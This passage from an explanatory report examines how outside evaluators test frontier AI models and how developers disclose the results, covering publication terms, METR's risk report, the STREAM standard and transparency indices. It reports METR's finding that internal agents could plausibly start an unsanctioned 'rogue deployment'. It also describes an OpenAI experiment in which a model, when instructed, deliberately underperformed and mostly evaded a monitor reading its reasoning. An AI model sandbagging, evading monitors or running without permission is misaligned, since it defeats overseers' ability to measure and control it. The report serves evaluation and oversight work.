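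Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator could use word probabilities to work out a model's size and design, or use a model without safeguards for a cyberattack. One who works for several companies might carry know-how between them. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs, on-site reading rooms and a single contact person. Their argument is plausible but relies mostly on analogy. They concede that the most advanced privacy tools still need to become more efficient and easier to run before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

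### Who decides what to publish

The evaluator usually sends its draft to the developer before publishing. What the developer may do with the draft affects how much readers can trust the final version.

OpenAI's 2025 post includes excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Under one excerpt, an evaluator may publish its work only after OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing. OpenAI's confidential information includes the outputs of an unreleased model and the evaluator's own results from using it. Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator might not be free to tell readers that OpenAI had to approve the publication.

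OpenAI says it reviews drafts to protect confidential information and check the facts. Those purposes are reasonable, but the excerpts do not limit its power to them. OpenAI has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and others, but readers cannot tell whether it refused any or what it asked evaluators to change.

The terms for OpenAI's new on-site assessments are better. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Under the publication terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information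 or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

The research nonprofit Transluce describes different terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks, starting in early December 2026, to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. OpenAI covers the computing costs, but Transluce takes no payment. Transluce controls the text of its report, apart from redactions. It will disclose what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Every evaluator should disclose this, because a list of refusals shows readers what the evaluator wanted to examine but could not.

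However, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings. If OpenAI never releases the model, the public will not learn what Transluce found in it.

Critics think the arrangement falls short of what OpenAI promised. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not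 on a pre-approved list. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The critics seem right about the promise, and Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. But the critics could object so specifically only because the evaluators had published their terms. The 2025 contracts would have made those terms confidential by default.

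A developer may also want time to fix a problem before an evaluator publishes it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made time for such fixes one of its seven principles for outside assessments. A delay is sensible if criminals could exploit the flaw, but harder to justify if the evaluator found that the company ignored its own rules. Evaluators could help readers judge a delay by stating when they told the developer and when they published.

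The evaluator's draft may also lead the developer to change its own report. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy. METR published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differed, so readers could compare its criticism of the first version with its view of the second. It also promised a further update if the final public version changed in a way that affected its opinion.

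### METR's *Frontier Risk Report*

METR used a different process for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which it published on 19 May 2026, about two months after the assessment period ended. The report covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw written reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing.
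2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information, but it did not ask for approval.

No company had the right to veto the public report. METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, some of which required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the project without METR telling anyone. It could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about itself. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

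METR acknowledged that its dependence on good relationships with the companies informally influenced what it published. It challenged relatively few redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these compromises makes the report easier to trust. But letting companies withdraw without public notice is a serious weakness. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and withdrawn, the public report could have looked the same. Companies with bad results have the most reason to withdraw, so those that remain may look better than the industry as a whole. Announcing the participants at the start and naming any that left, even without giving a reason, would be a simple remedy.

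The anonymity also makes the results less useful. METR's general finding was that internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. Someone deciding which company to work for, invest in or regulate would also want to know where that risk was greatest, but METR deliberately avoided inviting such comparisons. Anonymity may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part.

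The assessment was not tied to any release, and METR tentatively plans to run a similar one in late 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that broad access let METR state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed.

### Standards for evaluators

Readers could compare outside tests more easily if evaluators worked under the same minimum terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published such terms in a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, which helped write it, applies its five parts as follows:

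- **Access and resources.** SecureBio asks for a snapshot close to the one the developer will release, and also for one without safety filters or safety training. It reports which versions it got, and states publicly if its access was insufficient.
- **Conflicts of interest.** No funding depends on the results, and developers have no control over the organisation.
- **Autonomy.** SecureBio chooses its methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see the report in advance so that they can point out confidential business information.
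- **Methods and results.** It discloses the tests, tools, settings, results and dates of access.
- **Sensitive information.** It withholds dangerous biological details and protected intellectual property. Developers cannot redact a result to hide poor performance, and SecureBio tells readers whether redactions materially affect its conclusions.

This last rule conflicts with a general right of approval like the one in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts. A developer that can refuse permission for any reason can hide an unfavourable finding without redacting it. In practice developers may be more flexible, since SecureBio has published its own report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

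SecureBio also protects its tests from developers, because a company that knows the questions could train its model on them, and the score would then mean little. It keeps some tasks entirely private and checks whether models do worse on those than on the tasks it has shared. It does not give developers the answers, and it reports only overall scores so that they cannot tell which tasks to work on. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that evaluators need this kind of protection as much as developers need theirs. Cryptographically secure testing environments could help, and *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes their use in tests of Google DeepMind's models.

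Keeping test questions private can make a score more trustworthy, but it also prevents outside experts from checking whether the questions were any good. SecureBio plans to state which of its tests are private, so readers will at least know which scores have this problem.

AEF-1 is voluntary, and evaluators wrote it for themselves. Transluce will use it to describe the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body of their own. Developers know what access is practical and secure, but if the new body sets terms for outside tests, developers will be making rules for the people who evaluate them. The body would be more credible if evaluators had a real say in those rules and could publish their objections.

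### Government tests and the European rule

Governments also test models, and the public usually sees less of those tests. The main American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Tech Policy Press. The publication argues that such testing is not independent of industry influence and focuses on national security at the expense of matters such as privacy. Some public information about government tests comes from the companies themselves. For example, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its voluntary work with the American and British institutes.

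UK AISI has published a good deal about its general methods, but the American government has kept secret its framework for deciding which frontier models companies can release. The group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued for them. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little.

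Officials have good reason to hide test questions about weapons, but they seem to have much less reason to hide the general standard for passing. Outsiders can't tell what a pass means unless they know the standard. Without helping anyone build a weapon, a government institute could also disclose which model and version it tested, when, in which broad areas, and whether the developer made changes as a result.

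The EU's Code of Practice goes further than the American state laws by requiring signatories to supplement their own testing for systemic risks with tests by qualified, independent outside evaluators. A developer is exempt if, for the risk in question, its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It is also exempt if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

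The second exemption is understandable, because few groups have both the expertise and the security to test, for example, whether a model could help with biological weapons. But a developer could also fail to find an evaluator because it offered only a week's access and demanded a veto over publication. The AI Office should therefore ask what terms the developer offered, as well as for proof that it searched. A developer that uses either exemption should say so in its public summary, because readers might otherwise assume that an outsider had tested the model.

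### Is a named evaluator evidence of safety?

A list of respected evaluators in a model report can reassure readers without giving them evidence, an objection Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports for NPR that many questions remain about the science of these tests and the independence of the people who run them. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

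There is something to be said for the name. A developer that invites an outsider runs the risk of a bad report, so the invitation suggests that it doesn't expect one. How much this is worth depends on the ratio

P(developer names an evaluator | model is safe) ÷ P(developer names an evaluator | model is dangerous).

Suppose developers name an evaluator for 95% of safe models and 90% of dangerous ones. The ratio of these rates is about 1.06, so a reader who was 80% confident that a model was safe should become about 81% confident on seeing the name. These figures are invented, but the ratio will be close to 1 wherever developers routinely name evaluators, and a right to veto publication makes it less risky for a developer with a dangerous model to invite an evaluator.

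The named evaluator may also disagree with the developer. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anyone who knew only that METR had reviewed the report would probably have assumed that METR found the support adequate.

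A favourable result may come from testing a model at the wrong stage of its development. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a test of the final snapshot could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. For some risks, nobody knows how to run a decisive test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, and wants the evidence itself to be open.

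So readers learn very little from an evaluator's name without the terms and the result of the test. The table shows how the developer of Model A, the invented model from earlier, could report its two outside tests. The added details are also invented.

| | Biology firm, day 100 | Outside evaluator, day 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Expert probing by four virologists | Independent evaluation of deception |
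| Payment | Fee, whatever the result | None; the developer covered computing costs |
| Version | Final snapshot, safeguards on | Final snapshot, safeguards on and off |
| Access | Black-box, without written reasoning | Black-box, with written reasoning |
| Information | Intended uses | The developer's own test results |
| Time and work completed | Three days; all planned sessions | Five days; 6 of 12 planned tests |
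| Control over publication | Developer must approve any text | Developer may redact secrets; evaluator may describe the effect |
| Result | Fairly good advice on working with viruses | No deception in 100 runs of each completed test |

Readers could now treat the biology firm's finding as a minimum, because the safeguards were on and may have limited the model's performance. They would also know that the firm could not publicly correct the developer's summary without permission. The evaluator had more freedom, but in 100 runs it would probably miss a form of deception that occurs once in 200, and six of its tests are unfinished. The obvious request is for the developer to give the evaluator more time, which it could do even after releasing the model on day 140.

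## What must a report say for others to judge an evaluation?

The biology firm in the last example found that Model A gave "fairly good advice on working with viruses". Even readers who know the terms of that test can't tell whether the advice was at the level of a student or a professor. A numerical score looks more exact, but outsiders can do little with it unless they know how the developer produced it. The most detailed list of what they need is STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers published in August 2025. Three of those researchers applied it to reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found large gaps in each.

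### What a bare score leaves out

Suppose the developer of Model A publishes one result. The model answered 62 of 100 questions correctly on a test about fixing failed virology experiments, and human experts averaged 55%, so the model seems to have beaten the experts.

But the 100 questions are only a sample of those the developer could have asked, and another 100 would probably have produced a different score. If a model gets a proportion *p* of *n* questions right, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

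*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A score of 62 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 ± 0.095, or about 52.5% to 71.5%. The experts' 55% is within that range, so the test is not enough to tell whether the model is better than they are. With a score of 62%, the developer would have needed about 185 questions for the interval to exclude 55%. The experts' average is uncertain too. If it came from 15 people whose scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, its 95% confidence interval would be about 47% to 63%.

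Four more details could change the interpretation. One is which version of the model the developer tested. If the safeguards were on and the model refused 12 questions, with each refusal counted as wrong, it might have scored as much as 74% without the safeguards.

Readers also need to know how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the model's best performance (elicitation). If the model had one attempt at each question and no internet access, its score of 62% is a minimum, since a criminal could search the web and try again. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), most risk evaluations tend to underestimate worst-case harm for similar reasons.

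The grading could instead have made the score too high. If another AI model marked the answers, virologists who rechecked them might reject 7 of the 62 it passed. Model A's score would then fall to 55%, the same as the experts'.

Finally, the report should state the threshold for concern and when the developer set it. If the developer had decided beforehand to strengthen its safeguards at 50%, it should now do so, whether or not the model beats the experts. If the threshold was 70%, the model scored below it, but the interval extends above it, so the developer should probably test further. If the developer picked the threshold after seeing the score, readers can't tell whether it chose a convenient one.

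### What STREAM covers

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports" (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), sets out 28 criteria in six groups. No test has to meet all 28, because some are alternatives. For example, the criteria for human graders don't apply to a test that a computer marks. A typical test has to meet between 19 and 23.

The first group is about the threat. A developer should describe who might misuse the model, how, and which ability would help them. One of the standard's sample texts describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make a known pathogen. The developer should then explain why the test is a reasonable stand-in for that danger and include a typical question with an answer, redacted if necessary. It should also state which scores would be strong evidence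 that the model has the dangerous ability, or lacks it, and whether the developer chose those scores before running the test.

These two kinds of evidence need not be equally conclusive. In another sample text, novices average 60% on an easy multiple-choice test. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, but a higher score is only a reason to test further. By that standard, Model A's 62% would call for more testing.

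Nine criteria concern the **test itself**. The developer should give the number of questions, the answer format, the scoring method, and who wrote and checked the answer key. If it used only part of a longer test, it should explain how it chose the questions. Readers need the answer format because guessing can raise scores. On a test with four options per question, a model that could answer 49 of 100 questions and chose at random on the rest would average about 62 correct. For open-ended answers, readers need the graders' qualifications, their instructions and how often they agreed. If an AI model did the grading, readers need to know which one and whether anyone compared its marks with a human's, since AI graders sometimes give higher marks to answers from models of their own family.

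Under **elicitation**, the developer should identify the exact version it tested and say how it differs from the released one. It should list the active safeguards and describe any attempts to get around them. It should also describe the prompts, tools and limits on computing power. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing with and without safeguards, partly because removing them does not always raise the score. On two chemical and biological tests, one OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without.

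The **results** should include an average or another suitable statistic, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs and any scores from different conditions. McCaslin and colleagues expect the highest score to be useful too, because one dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. In their invented example, a model's average score rises from 47.3% to 63.7% when testers give it better supporting software and more time, and count the best of five attempts.

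For the **human baseline**, the developer should report how many people took the test, what expertise they had and how they were recruited. It should also report how much time participants had, what they could look up and whether they had a reason to try hard. Bored experts score lower, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer that has no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on comparisons with earlier models, because each new model may look only slightly more capable than the last while the absolute level of capability becomes alarming.

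The last group covers the **conclusion**. A developer should state how risky it thinks the model is and how much each test contributed to its judgement. It should describe what evidence would have changed that judgement, forecast how performance might improve over the next few months, and disclose any notable disagreements among staff. It should state how long staff had to consider the results before release.

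### How the grading works

For each criterion, McCaslin and colleagues set a minimum requirement and a longer list of requirements for full credit. A report gets 1 point if it meets the minimum and all or most of the rest, 0.5 if it meets only the minimum, and 0 if it doesn't meet the minimum. The table applies one criterion from each group to an invented report on Model A's test.

| Group | What the developer discloses | What is missing | Points |
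|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | A score of 70% would be strong evidence of a dangerous ability | The reason for 70%, and when the developer chose it | 0.5 |
| Test | 100 questions from a longer test | The length of the full test, and how the developer chose the 100 | 0.5 |
| Elicitation | The tested version is identical to the released one, with all safeguards on | Nothing | 1 |
| Results | 62% | Any measure of uncertainty | 0 |
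| Human baseline | 15 experts, all with doctorates in virology | How the developer recruited them | 0.5 |
| Conclusion | The model is "medium risk" | What evidence would have changed this | 0 |

Adding up the points would be misleading because some gaps are more serious than others. Without an interval, readers may wrongly believe that the model beat the experts. Not knowing how the developer recruited those experts is a smaller problem. McCaslin and colleagues suggest charting the grade for each criterion.

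They consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion. They give half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

Information counts only if it is in the report itself, so a developer can't rely on a baseline published in someone else's paper. This rule saves readers from searching several documents and makes omissions easier to notice. It should add little work, since many criteria need only a few sentences and the standard comes with a three-page template.

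### Who shaped the standard

The standard grew out of a checklist by Luca Righetti of GovAI. Three lead authors each expanded it separately, merged their drafts, and sent the result to 23 outside experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The experts were chosen for their experience with transparency standards, biological and chemical testing, or the misuse of biological and chemical weapons. The authors revised the text after receiving comments, adapting or dropping criteria that reviewers considered too sensitive. They also asked companies and evaluators whether the demands were practical. Separately, five people used a near-final version to grade two real reports, and the authors clarified the wording where needed.

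The experts helped make the standard clearer and more workable, but their involvement does not prove that the standard makes evaluations more reliable. Several authors also work for organisations that test models or design the tests, including METR and SecureBio. These authors know from experience what reports leave out, but they may value methodological detail more than other readers do.

McCaslin and colleagues began with chemical and biological tests because governments have long studied this kind of misuse, and there is more agreement than in many other fields about which AI abilities would be dangerous. They limited the first version of their standard to benchmarks because these are common in model reports. They thought the standard would be fairly easy to extend to cyberattacks or automated AI research. They also expected to revise it, but no later version appears to have come out by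 December 2026.

### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the three researchers independently graded most of the tests, though only one did the first round of grading for Gemini. All three then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. They sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing.

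The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long biology questions. The best result in the Claude report was 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report was 5 of 19. Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, eight of them fully. The companies could therefore have improved a good deal by copying one another. For example, on a virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

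None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues highlighted three of these omissions: sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion. They suspected that developers left out the first two partly for security or commercial reasons. The section on what to withhold covers this problem.

Reed and colleagues also showed how much a missing detail can matter. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. When they added human scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

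OpenAI had also used an easier version of that test, in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. When SecureBio, which created the test, later asked the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the original scores did not show. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method at the time, because SecureBio published it only after OpenAI's report.

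The third case, from the Claude report, was a private 33-question test of knowledge about biological weapons. Anthropic published no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something. With only 33 questions, a score of 62% also has a 95% confidence interval of about 17 percentage points either way.

These findings are now mainly of historical interest. The companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available. All three graders had helped write the standard, and they acknowledged that others might reasonably grade some items differently.

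### How reports from 2026 compare

Reports now contain more of what STREAM calls for, at least in places. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, uses SecureBio's harder format for the virology test. It also gives the number of questions and a threshold for concern for each of these tests:

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
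| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Finding errors in lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge of biological threats | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

The last column makes a large difference on the 60-question test. Astra scored well below the threshold but refused so many questions that its real ability might be well above the threshold. OpenAI explains that counting every refusal as a success gives an upper limit. Leaving out the refused questions would give about 86%, still above the threshold.

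The thresholds for the first two tests are based on the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile. For the protocol test, OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. Astra seems to fall short, but by the formula above, the interval around its adjusted score runs from about 36% to 55%. The top of that interval just reaches the threshold, so the result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

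OpenAI explains its conclusion fairly well too. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of four such tests, although two of those three may have become too easy. OpenAI therefore treats the model as having "High" biological and chemical capability as a precaution. It also gives some indication of what evidence would change its mind, saying that laboratory studies with human participants might do so. OpenAI's introduction to the tests describes elicitation only as a variety of methods, such as prompting and supporting software, which is not enough detail for a reader to repeat the tests.

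The system card also has a dated list of changes. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI corrected its scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test. STREAM has no criterion for corrections, and a later version should add one.

Google DeepMind has published more about threats. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, from November 2025, describes how the company uses published research, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgement to identify dangerous scenarios. The company acknowledges that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain because there is little data.

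Anthropic's conclusions have become harder to trace to its evaluation scores. Its reports still mark some scores as notable, but according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, the company now relies less on scores that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

Such an assessment can take in evidence that no single score captures, but it is harder to check. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reproduced in *claude fable 5*, Anthropic judged that the models did not cross its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In July, Anthropic based part of its case for Claude Opus 5 on the finding that it was not more capable overall than Fable 5. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts this reasoning for thresholds that the earlier model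 did not pass, but complains that the tests of autonomy no longer distinguish between models and that Anthropic is relying on "vibes". If the earlier judgement was wrong, the later one probably is too, which is the problem with comparing models that McCaslin and colleagues warned about. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which rates AI companies, urges Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

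### Guidance from government institutes

The Canadian AI Safety Institute takes a broader approach than STREAM. Its guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, appears on the website of the country's industry department, ISED. It applies to any evaluator and any subject. At a minimum, evaluators should disclose:

- the purpose of the evaluation and the kind of use it represents;
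- what they measured and how;
- the model or system they tested and its settings;
- the uncertainty and limits of the results;
- any potential conflicts of interest.

The Canadian institute's recommendations overlap with much of STREAM but give more attention to conflicts of interest. McCaslin and colleagues ask who helped build a test, while the institute wants evaluators to disclose their whole relationship with the developer. The institute also asks whether a score represents one attempt or the hundreds that a determined criminal might make. If a model gives a usable answer in 5% of attempts, someone who asks 50 times has about a 92% chance of getting at least one, assuming the attempts are independent.

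The institute wants almost every evaluation to include a confidence interval. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may not be better. The simple formula used for Model A would give 76% to 90%, so evaluators should also name their method. Overlapping intervals are only a rough guide to whether two models differ. When both models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question can reveal a smaller difference.

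STREAM is stricter about conclusions. Unlike the Canadian guidance, it specifically asks evaluators to state what would have changed their minds, how long they had to consider the results and whether colleagues disagreed, and it has a grading system. The institute reasonably worries that overly rigid rules would encourage gaming, but readers can't easily use its general advice to show that a report is inadequate.

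The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten governmental members include Canada, has written more technical advice. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's first guidance document was complete by July. The network's *Best Practice* advises evaluators who use automated tests to record each change they make to a test and its effect on the results, and to check automatic grading against human judgement on a representative sample. It doesn't cover the interpretation of results, where STREAM's last group of criteria would be most useful.

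### A good report on the wrong test

A developer could meet all of STREAM's applicable criteria and still have a poor evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues say that they judge only the reporting, and that nobody should use the grades to decide whether a model is safe. If Model A's main danger is that it can design a new virus, a perfect report on its ability to fix failed experiments would not reveal this. Readers might notice from the description of the threat that the developer ran the wrong test, but they would not learn how well the model designs viruses.

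The model might also have underperformed on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it would underperform without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed on purpose, and describing the test more fully would not solve that problem.

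STREAM also covers only part of the evidence. Its advice on uplift studies with human participants is preliminary, though developers rely on these studies more as benchmarks become too easy. Researchers can't recruit terrorists or have volunteers make a dangerous pathogen, so they must use substitute participants and tasks, and readers need to know how close those are to the real threat. More generally, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), existing assessments vary so much in rigour, scope and reproducibility that it is hard to compare models or follow changes over time.

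Finally, a developer may run several tests and report only one of them, even if it reports that one well. Suppose that the developer gives Model A five similar tests of 100 questions each, and that the model's true ability on all of them is 62%. The lowest of the five scores will be about 56% on average. A developer that published only that score, with its interval and every other detail, could get full marks for its reporting of the test while making the model look no better than the experts. Outsiders would need a record of all the tests the developer ran to discover this.

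## How much do developers disclose in practice?

Disclosure varies widely by company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish substantial reports on their main models, mostly about tests run before release. xAI launched one of its leading models without a report, and the largest Chinese developers have published safety results for very few of their models. Researchers have built several scoring systems to compare companies, but none measures what share of its risk evaluations a company discloses, because outsiders don't know how many it ran.

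### Three scoring systems

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on how open they are about their models in general, including the data they use. The *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) grades nine companies on their safety practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates the promises in 12 companies' safety frameworks. All three cover whole companies or policies, while STREAM grades the reporting of single tests.

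| | Transparency index | Safety index | Framework rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contents** | 100 indicators, applied to one main model per company | 37 indicators in six domains | 65 criteria, applied to the written framework only |
| **Weights** | One point each | Chosen by each reviewer within a domain; the six domains count equally | Fixed for every criterion |
| **Scorers** | University researchers, led from Stanford | A panel of seven outside experts | Staff of SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management |
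| **Companies' part** | May submit their own report; 7 of 13 did | May answer a survey; 5 of 9 did | The published method includes none |
| **Latest results** | Average of 40 out of 100 | From C+ (Anthropic) to F (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) | From 34% (Anthropic) to 8% (Cohere); median 18% |

### The transparency index

The average score on the transparency index fell from 58 to 40 between its last two editions, according to FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026*. This doesn't necessarily mean that companies became that much more secretive, because the scoring also changed. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the researchers added new indicators, made several old ones stricter and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. If those four scored badly, they would have lowered the average even if no other company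 had changed. Some of the decline may still reflect less disclosure, since the news site AIgazine reports that the researchers found companies less open than in earlier years about how they train their models and control risks.

IBM came first with 95 points, while Mistral scored 18 and Midjourney, which makes image generators, scored 14. IBM does not build the most capable models, so most readers would not look to its reports for evidence about bioweapons or cyberattacks. A company can earn many points by describing its training data without telling the public what harm its model could help someone cause.

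The scores are also based on older models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 and Grok 3 among them, and all five companies have since released newer models.

### The safety index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index about twice a year. Its researchers collect public evidence and send each company a survey. The seven reviewers then grade the companies in the domains they know best, and the institute averages the grades. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell which indicators most affected a company's result.

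None of the ten indicators for information sharing, in which Anthropic got a B+, is specifically about test results, although this is one of the two domains (of six) that sound as if they measure disclosure. Companies get credit for publishing their system prompts (the standing instructions they give a chatbot), signing the European code, endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence and answering the institute's survey.

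The risk assessment domain, which is closer to this report's subject, covers dangerous-capability tests, elicitation, uplift trials with human participants, outside review, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who find flaws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. The other four companies got failing grades.

A company's risk assessment grade reflects both how well it tests and how much it reports. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish a company with poor practices from one that is merely secretive, and that it must assume official reports are true. A low grade is therefore a reasonable sign that outsiders have little evidence, but it doesn't prove that the company failed to run the tests.

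### Working out one score

The framework rating has the most precise-looking numbers. Stelling and colleagues give Google DeepMind 43% for "transparency of evaluation results", which has two parts:

| Part | Weight | Google DeepMind's score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing results with relevant people and bodies | 85% | 50% | 42.5 points |
| Promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 15% | 0% | 0 points |
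| **Total** | 100% | | **42.5, rounded to 43%** |

Google DeepMind did not publish 43% of its results. In its framework, the company says only that it "aims" to alert officials when a model crosses one of its danger thresholds and seriously threatens the public. It does not commit to sharing evaluation results with the public. The raters who read the framework gave this half marks for sharing.

The only possible scores for the first part were 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. That part made up 85% of the total, so a company that scored nothing on the second part could get only 0, 8.5, 21, 42.5, 64, 76.5 or 85% overall, after rounding. Google DeepMind got 42.5%, while OpenAI and Microsoft each got 64%, the next possible total. A single judgement about wording accounts for this 21-point gap, and Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people might disagree about such judgements.

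All twelve companies scored zero for the second part, because none promises in its framework to let outside evaluators write their reports independently. Some evaluators have since negotiated better terms, as Apollo Research did for its work inside OpenAI, but a company can offer such terms to one evaluator and refuse them to the next. A promise in the framework would be harder to withdraw, particularly now that California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

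The score has almost no effect on a company's overall rating. Transparency of evaluation results makes up 10% of one half of one of the four equally weighted dimensions, so its share of the total is

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.0125, or 1.25%.

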